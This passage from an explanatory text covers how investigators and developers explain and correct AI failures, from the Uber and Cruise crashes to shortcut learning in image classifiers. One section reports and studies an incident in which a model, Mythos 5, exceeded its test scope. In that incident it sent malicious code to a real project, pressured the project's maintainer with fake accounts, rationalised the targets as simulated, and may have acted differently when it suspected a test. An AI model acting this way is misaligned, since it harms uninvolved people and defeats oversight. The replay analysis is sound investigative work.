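| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ended; sounded an alert and began to slow |

The software detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design made changes of label dangerous, because it predicted an object's path from its past positions but stopped using those positions each time the label changed. Without that history, it treated her as stationary. Once a label had lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, and never that she would keep walking across the road. Even the right label might not have helped, since WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design made no allowance for people crossing away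 from a crosswalk.

The suppressed braking was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so when the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

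The but-for answer about the delay depends heavily on the outcome in question. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing about 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres away from her. If it had immediately begun slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop, so it would still have reached her, but at about 18 mph instead of 39. The delay may therefore have made little difference to whether the car hit her but a large difference to whether she died.

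Other factors pass the but-for test more clearly. Volvo simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). That claim covers many changes at once, so we can't tell from it which of them would have saved her.

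The NTSB chose the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it named were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to guard against their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's errors appear in the findings as a risk that Uber had failed to manage. This selection is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what Uber and its operator should have done, which the data recorder could not provide.

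The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil actions for damages. Other bodies dealt with those questions. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with the woman's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), owned the taxi and commissioned an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes.

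The software had performed well up to the first impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. An investigator who asked only why the taxi hit her would have blamed the other driver and investigated no further.

The worse decision came after the taxi's left wheel ran over the woman and the taxi stopped (Carrier Management, 2024). The software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side collision, and it was supposed to pull over after a side collision. So instead of staying where it was, the taxi drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

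According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the sensors were working, and the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to register that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb. Misreading the collision clearly passes the but-for test for the dragging. The other two errors may also pass, since the taxi might not have pulled over if the software had tracked the person underneath it or had located the taxi correctly.

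The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise then accounted for the accident to the authorities, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed federal, state and city officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had struck the woman first. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars.

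Cruise's account of the first impact was true, but it left out the part that mattered most to anyone deciding whether the taxis were safe. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That conclusion is limited because Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, although it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

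### What the investigators worked from

Investigators reached these findings without using feature attribution. In Tempe, they had the software's logged classifications and predictions, a video of the operator, the design rules for tracking and braking, and Volvo's simulations. In San Francisco, they had camera footage, logs and Cruise's internal messages. Most of the decisive facts concerned how the parts of each system worked together, under rules that engineers had written down. In Tempe, for example, the software discarded the woman's tracking history when it changed her label, which a saliency map could not have shown.

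The NTSB did not establish why the classifier kept changing the object's label, and an explanation method might have helped explain this. Perhaps the training data contained few people pushing bicycles at night. Knowing that would have helped Uber repair the classifier, but it would hardly have changed the account of the accident, because software that discards an object's past movements whenever its label changes is dangerous whatever causes the change.

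### What the system has to record beforehand

Both inquiries depended on data that the companies had chosen to keep. Vehicle rules guarantee much less data. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to carry an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from about the last five seconds before a crash. American rules set standards for recorders but don't require manufacturers to fit them. In December 2024, the US regulator decided to lengthen the recording period to 20 seconds for later models.

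In Tempe, a five-second recording would have started after the software first detected the woman. It would have shown a car travelling at a steady speed without braking, but not how the software had classified her. The recording might not have been saved, because these recorders normally save data only when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 39 mph slows by only about 2 km/h.

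United Nations Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping to have an additional recorder. It logs when the automation was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this log to establish whether the driver or the automation was in control, which matters for fault and liability, but they cannot use it to establish why the car failed to react.

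In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka called for every robot and autonomous system to carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that would log its sensor data and internal decisions. IEEE 7001, an engineering standard published in 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including incident investigators, so that a buyer or regulator can specify how transparent a system must be. For investigators, the higher levels broadly call for a log of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A planner that follows written rules can log which rule it applied, but a neural network has no comparable reason to log. Its developers would have to store a post-hoc explanation, which may not reflect how the network reached its decision.

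It is safer to store what an investigator needs to rerun the decision: the sensor data, the exact version of every model, the classifications and predicted paths, the chosen plan and any action the system held back. The University of York's guidance for cars cites a similar recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate a decision-making system after an incident, and that the system should store key data from before, during and after it.

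### Rules, observations and actions

Daniel Omeiza and Lars Kunze, who wrote that guidance, also describe how to turn such records into an account of one decision. They build a tree from road rules, the car's observations and its actions. Each path through the tree gives an explanation, and they worked out by hand what each path implied about accountability in a left-turn scenario.

Suppose the rule is that a turning car must give way to oncoming traffic. If the log shows that the car observed an oncoming van and turned anyway, the path leads to a broken rule, and the investigator should examine the planner. If the car did not observe the van, the turn complied with the rule given what the car had seen, and the investigator should examine the perception system. The investigator can follow a different branch to answer a different question, such as why the car did not wait.

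Participants in a related user study who received "why not" explanations did better than the other groups on most driving events, though not on near misses. The tree is useful because, unlike the logs alone, it connects what the car did to a standard that people already accept. But it relies on the car's own observations. In Tempe, the tree would have contained no pedestrian to give way to, and the car would have appeared to follow the rules until the last moments. Investigators therefore need independent evidence of what was on the road, and the tree is more useful for showing which rule a car broke than for testing what caused the crash.

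### Replaying an AI agent's misconduct

When an accident involves a software agent, investigators can sometimes rerun the event with the facts changed, which crash investigators cannot do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing how well several models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

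The tests themselves contributed to the models' behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had set some tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods, and that it had not thought it necessary to tell the models to leave real people alone.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested the simple explanation that it took them for characters in the exercise. If that was the reason, the model should have stopped once it learned that they were real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced an investigation of this and other questions about the model's conduct.

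During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary from the point just before the malicious submission. They added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

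This experiment applies the but-for test. If it changed only one fact, it would have the same weakness as the panel and the coat, because the model could ignore one sign that the maintainer was real and rely on other signs that he was not. The investigators therefore added as many as 16 facts, in varying combinations.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But the model continued the attack in every observed replay, even with all 16 facts. Adding a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack made much more difference, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

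So the difference was not due to a lack of information about the maintainer. It is harder to say whether the model's belief made the difference, because the investigators could control what it was told but not what it concluded. In some replays it still wrote that the maintainer was simulated, despite explicit statements that he was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably using a form of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, clearly invalid arguments were more common in its answers than in those of any other model they compared, and every invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured the view that he was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

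The starting point of a replay may also affect the result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two organisations' analyses, reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that the model almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. AISI's replays started late, when the malicious code was about to go out. A fact that made no difference at that point might have changed the model's behaviour several hours earlier.

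The two organisations agree that newer models behaved better in such tests, but differ about why. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they suspected a test, a suspicion they mentioned far more often than Mythos 5 did. The value of a replay depends on how closely it resembles the original event, and a model that notices a difference may behave differently.

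### From one accident to a failure rate

The replays of Mythos 5 give a rate only for a model already on the brink of an attack, and don't show how often a model gets there. To estimate that, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios resembling the incident, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of its runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's earlier and much wider search for a separate set of incidents, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Both figures are correct, but they are almost impossible to compare, because the 100 scenarios invited this kind of misconduct and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave no opportunity for it.

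Estimating a crash rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of miles driven in similar conditions, and an estimate based on one crash is still very imprecise. Suppose a fleet has one fatal crash in two million miles. If such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in about 79 million miles to one in about 360,000. A complete explanation of the crash does not narrow that range, but the company can use it to decide which conditions to count, such as how often its cars meet people crossing away from a crosswalk and how often the software reclassifies those people as they cross.

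## Correcting a wrong decision

An accident investigator can stop once they have correctly explained the crash. The developers then have to correct the system, which here means removing the cause of the known error so that the system does not fail in the same way again.

Changing only the one wrong output is a patch. Suppose the developers add the picture of the man in front of the bus to the training data, label it "pedestrian" and retrain. The classifier may memorise that picture, in which case it would pass a test on the same image and still miss the next person who walks in front of a bus. A patch is sometimes useful. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income, the applicant should get a new decision at once, whatever the lender later does about its data entry. But developers can't tell a correction from a patch until they test other cases with the same cause, and they need to know the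 cause to choose those cases.

### Five causes of the same mistake

The classifier could have missed the man for at least five reasons, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | How it could have hidden the man | Where to look for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Annotators had labelled people like him as part of an advertisement | Influential training examples | Correct the labels |
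| Missing kind of case | The training data had almost no people in front of buses | Influential training examples, counts of similar cases | Collect more such pictures |
| Shortcut | Painted panels nearly always meant "advertisement" in training | Feature attributions and counterfactuals over many images | Break the link in the data, or penalise reliance on the panel |
| Faulty input | Dirt or compression had altered the camera image | The stored input, compared with training images | Fix the camera or the software that prepares its images |
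| Wrong objective | Training counted a missed person as no worse than a false alarm | The training objective and the decision threshold | Change the objective or the threshold |

The causes can combine. If the training data contain hundreds of painted panels and hardly any people in front of them, the missing cases create the shortcut.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model, or the input at the time of use. Its example of a fault in the model is a bug that resets trained weights to their starting values. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* lists simpler mistakes, such as swapping two classes or encoding the target wrongly. These are worth ruling out first because they are quick to check and retraining would not fix them.

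An explanation of one decision rarely exposes a wrong objective, since the model may be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, because hospitals had given these patients better care and the recorded outcomes reflected it. Molnar calls this a shortcut and points out that the model had no data on later treatment. It could equally count as a wrong objective, because the labels were right but the model predicted how patients fared under the usual care. The hospital needed to know how they would fare without that care, which more records from the same hospitals would not have shown.

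### Wrong labels and missing cases

When the fault lies in the training data, influence functions are a natural first method for finding it. Koh and Liang tested them on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails, after reversing the labels of a random tenth. They ranked each email by its influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the filter would do on that email if it had never trained on it. Mislabelled emails tend to score higher than correctly labelled ones, because few similar emails support their labels and the filter can match those labels only by fitting the emails individually. In their simulation, checking emails in order of this ranking repaired the data with fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those the filter fitted worst.

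*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a test on handwritten digits, a tenth of which had random labels. Checking the 20 per cent of examples ranked highest by a closely related score caught over 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Checking the same number at random would have caught about 20 per cent.

A high score does not prove that a label is wrong. In the earlier case of averaging 1, 2 and 9, each number's self-influence is the square of its distance from the mean of 4, so the 9 scores 25, while the 1 and the 2 score 9 and 4. The 9 might be a typing error for 0.9 or a correct measurement. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports high scores for outliers as well as for mislabelled examples, and proposes using the ranking to choose examples for people to inspect. Automatically deleting the highest-scoring examples would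 be a mistake. If the training data contained only one picture of a man in front of a bus, correctly labelled, it would probably rank near the top, and deleting it would leave the system with no example of that scene to learn from.

Feature attributions are much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues reversed a tenth of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures. They then compared the attributions for the same picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's right label and one with its wrong label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. One would expect this if the attributions mainly show where the animal is, since that doesn't depend on the label.

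Koh and Liang also created a shortage of one kind of case in data on 20,000 diabetic patients, which they used to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weights did not clearly reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a child. Influence functions, however, showed that each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the prediction for one misclassified child. All four labels were correct, so a developer who saw this result should look for data on more children and leave those four records unchanged.

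### From a suspicion to a tested cause

An explanation gives the developers a suspect, and they still have to show that it caused the error. The work goes in a loop:

1. Explain the error, and preferably several others like it.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
3. Change only the suspected cause and see whether the output changes.
4. Repair the data, the training or the surrounding system.
5. Test the repaired system on new cases with the same cause, and check for new errors.

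It is tempting to skip the intervention, because a highlighted panel already looks like an answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, tested whether explanations help people work out what a classifier is using. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change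 is large, but there was no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow just by looking a second time, especially since the two mistakes were a strong hint.

Researchers call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

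In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such an effect in horse recognition, where nobody had planted it. They examined two classifiers that did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the model layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. In one classifier, a deep neural network, the horse and rider received the most relevance. In the other, an older type of classifier, most of the relevance went to the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

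They then changed only the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly changed the neural network's output. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The older classifier therefore needed the tag to recognise those horses, and the tag could make it report a horse where there was none.

Shortcuts also turned up in medicine. Several groups had reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined the data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted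 the diagnosis. A network could "just learn to recognize datasets", as Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), without learning anything about the disease.

On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem. The original networks also had it when only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease counted as positive, so the drop did not come merely from infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

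Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, which multiplied the network's odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. As a control, they made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size. Almost none had as large an effect, which suggests the network was not just reacting to clumsy editing.

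### Repairing the data

DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing X-rays to match the patients the system will serve. They also suggest changing the objective by replacing the yes-or-no label with a score for how much evidence of the disease is visible. Adding more data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which offers tools for finding problems in a collection before training.

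Developers can also test a dataset for a particular shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks called "detectives", each trained to detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the property is available as a shortcut. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only sharpness and contrast shortcuts in those three collections, and developers have to think of a property before they can train a detective for it.

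The crudest correction is to remove the misleading features. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94.0 per cent accuracy, partly by using authors' names and message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects. After people deleted many of the misleading features by hand, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the messages but rose to 69.0 per cent on the websites.

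### Repairing the training

Sometimes developers can't collect better data or cut the shortcut out. Ross and colleagues leave the data as they are and penalise the network for relying on features that someone has marked as irrelevant. Their training loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log p_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^2\;+\;\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $\sum_k\log p_{nk}$ with respect to that feature, $s_{nd}$, measures how sensitive the network's output is to it. The term penalizes this sensitivity only where $A_{nd}$ is 1. The last term discourages large weights $\theta$.

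To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to 96 per cent, the same as this kind of network achieves on digits without squares.

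The developer has to choose $\lambda_1$, which sets the strength of the penalty. Developers normally pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but this fails if those data contain the same shortcut, because the most accurate setting will be one that lets the model keep using it. Ross and colleagues advise making the first two terms roughly equal in size.

They also offer a method for when nobody knows which features to mark. They train a network, mark the features it is most sensitive to, and train another that has to avoid them. After a few rounds they have several networks that use different features, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy.

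Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put an expert into the training loop. The expert sees a prediction with its explanation and marks any highlighted part that should not matter. The developer can then apply a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, or add counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but the irrelevant part randomised. Counterexamples work with any model because they change only the data.

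The main case was a disease of sugar beet. A network identified diseased leaf samples with 99 per cent accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Explanations showed that it was using the jelly under the samples, and measurements confirmed that the jelly reflected light differently under healthy and inoculated leaves. A biologist marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. After retraining, the network relied on the leaf, often on the disease spots it had not used before.

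The table gives accuracy before and after each repair. For the grey squares, the figures with the shortcut intact come from training images.

| Task and shortcut | Repair | Shortcut intact | Shortcut scrambled or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious messages, names and headers | Features deleted by hand | 94.0% → 88.6% | 57.3% → 69.0% |
| Digits, grey square | Penalty | 99.6% before | 55% → about 96% |
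| Clothing, grey square | Three counterexamples per image | 97% → 92% | 48% → 85% |
| Clothing, grey square | Penalty | 97% → 89% | 48% → 85% |
| Horses and four other classes, source tag | Penalty | 78% → 73% | – |
| Beet leaves, jelly | Penalty | 99% → 95% | 50% → 82% |

These repairs lower accuracy wherever the shortcut still works, so they will look harmful to anyone who judges them on the usual test set. The beet figures in the last column also depend on how Schramowski and colleagues masked the jelly. When they filled the area around the leaf with the average colour of the whole image, the original network did no better than guessing. When they used the average colour of the background, it scored 81 per cent and the repaired network scored 87.

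The penalty does not always work. With ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, Schramowski and colleagues found no setting that made the network ignore the background completely. The method also assumes that the explanations are faithful and that the expert is right about what matters. The researchers acknowledge that even scientists do not always know the reasons for a prediction.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) combines these pieces into a procedure that developers repeat until they find no more weaknesses. They find a weakness by grouping explanations or visualising the concepts a network uses, then label the affected images and locate the artefact in them. Next, they retrain the network with a penalty or suppress the artefact inside it, and test again. They represent the artefact with a concept activation vector, the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates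 images with the artefact from images without it.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), the medical version of the procedure, reduces the work of labelling every affected image. A first batch of affected scans is enough to fit the vector. The developers then use the vector to score every other scan by how strongly it seems to contain the artefact, which helps them find affected scans they had missed. They update the labels, refit the vector and use it to mark where the artefact lies in each scan.

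### Testing the repaired system

A new explanation is weak evidence that a penalty has worked, because the penalty trains the network to produce the desired explanation. A gradient can be zero at an input where the feature matters, as in the earlier network whose output stopped rising at 1. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty on the training images and still depend on the shortcut. The developers should paste the tag onto the Ferrari again, since that intervention exposed the fault.

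The developers also need new cases to test the repair. If the repaired pedestrian classifier recognises every one of 300 new, independently chosen people in front of buses, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 such people. If they keep adjusting the classifier until it passes on the same 300 pictures, they can no longer claim that confidence.

Testing a network on images from another hospital helps, but DeGrave and colleagues warn against relying on this alone. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If either was linked with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

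A repair can also cause new errors. A classifier retrained on many more images of people in front of buses may start to detect the people in bus advertisements, causing the car to brake for them. The overall score may not reveal this, since it stays the same if the repair corrects 40 errors and introduces 40 new ones. The developers should therefore look at every test image that the old and new versions classify differently.

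### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The researchers in these cases found the shortcuts, but we can't infer from their successes how many others went unnoticed. To measure that, someone has to plant a shortcut and see whether people find it.

Adebayo and colleagues first trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could use the background, which filled most of the picture, as a shortcut. It could tell skies from forests 97 per cent of the time with no animals in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background.

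People made less use of the attributions than one might hope. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling a dog-breed classifier. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected models that gave obviously wrong labels, mainly because of the labels themselves.

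Attribution maps were also poor at revealing unsuitable inputs. When Adebayo and colleagues gave a picture of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradient map looked fairly similar to the map from a network trained on clothing (a similarity of 0.70), although the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later studied shortcuts that the user does not know about. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures in which a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background indicated one class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the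 network assign more than 85 per cent of them to that class. For a sound network, this figure had to be below 10 per cent.

When the image contained a tag, attributions highlighted it whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog pictures, Adebayo and colleagues compared plain gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it, so an engineer who trusted these maps would be at least as likely to suspect a sound network as a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

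They also compared the two kinds of network on images without a tag, which may be all the engineer has, and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for most methods the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar, at 0.32 to 0.42. Still, she would have no sound network for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image.

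Another 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated dog-breed classifiers. Only some learned in advance that there might be a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a shortcut, where 5 means the person would "definitely" recommend it.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
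| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the classifier, but only those who had both a warning and the concept test, TCAV, clearly rejected it. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes, so it suits someone who already has a suspicion to check.

The objection that Adebayo and colleagues tested the wrong people is only partly right. Half of their participants had trained models before, and the poor similarity scores involved no participants. Biecek and Samek do have a point about studies with novices. They reject the idea that a user study is the ultimate test of an explanation method, and they think tools for expert developers should be judged by whether they bring a measurable benefit.

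Some explanation methods also expose a shortcut better than others. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the planted-shortcut test and found that a smoothed form of integrated gradients exposed the shortcut better than the plain form. The smoothed form had also done better on the paper's tests of faithfulness.

The best reply comes from methods that compare many explanations at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for all the horse pictures by similarity, without telling the computer what to look for. Four groups emerged: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide ones. They then found that the neural network that had looked sound was using the borders of pictures as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. Software had filled in these borders to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes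 the filling was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

So explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, provided it affects enough pictures to form a group and shows up in a particular part of them. A slight blur might not show up in any one part. Someone also has to notice that something is wrong with the group, which is easier when the pictures share a blue border than when they are medical images whose relevant features are in doubt. Developers should therefore combine grouping with a list of possible shortcuts based on how people collected the data, such as the hospital, the scanner or the time of day, and test each one by intervention.

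### Correcting a language model

Tracing an error to its source is harder in a language model. To remove a false claim that the model has learned, a developer needs to find the training sentences it came from, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions often rank other sentences higher. Searching the training text for the claim is a sensible first step, though it will miss a fault that has no characteristic wording.

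Researchers can use circuit tracing to test a suspected cause inside the model, as they did when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California. But a replacement like this can correct only the answer at hand, because the model's weights stay the same.

Instructions are patches too. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack made attacks much rarer in the replays, but the model would presumably behave as before in any task where nobody thought to include the instruction. Retraining could remove the tendency itself, but it is hard to test whether it has, because a model may behave well only when a task looks like a test. Developers therefore need test cases that the model can't distinguish from real work.

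## Improving performance

Improving a system means raising a stated measure of its performance over the cases it will encounter, whereas correction starts from one wrong decision. Developers have to state the measure because a change that makes a system more accurate may also make it slower. They also have to specify the cases because the usual test set may not resemble the conditions in which the system will operate.

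A successful correction can lower a classifier's test score while improving its performance on the road. Suppose the pedestrian classifier recognises people partly by the pavement under their feet, and the developers retrain it to break that link. It may then miss more people on the pavement but fewer in the road, who make up 5 per cent of the people in the test set but 30 per cent of those the car meets.

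| | Detected on pavements | Detected in the road | Test score | Detected in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| After retraining | 96% | 90% | 95.7% | 94.2% |

The test score falls slightly, but the car now misses less than half as many people as before. With these figures, the repair is a net improvement whenever more than one person in sixteen is in the road. Conversely, developers could add thousands of night-time pictures and raise the detection rate everywhere, and the car could still miss the man in front of the bus.

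The University of York expects explanations to show developers how to improve a system most effectively. This standard is hard to meet because an explanation method can help and still be a poor use of time. Developers need to know whether collecting more data or ordinary tuning would have helped as much.

### Where explanations can act on a model

*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that use explanations to change a model, not just inspect it. Developers can use an explanation to change the training data, the features the network computes, the loss, the gradients or the trained model. The survey concludes that these methods can bring real benefits, but that their success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method.

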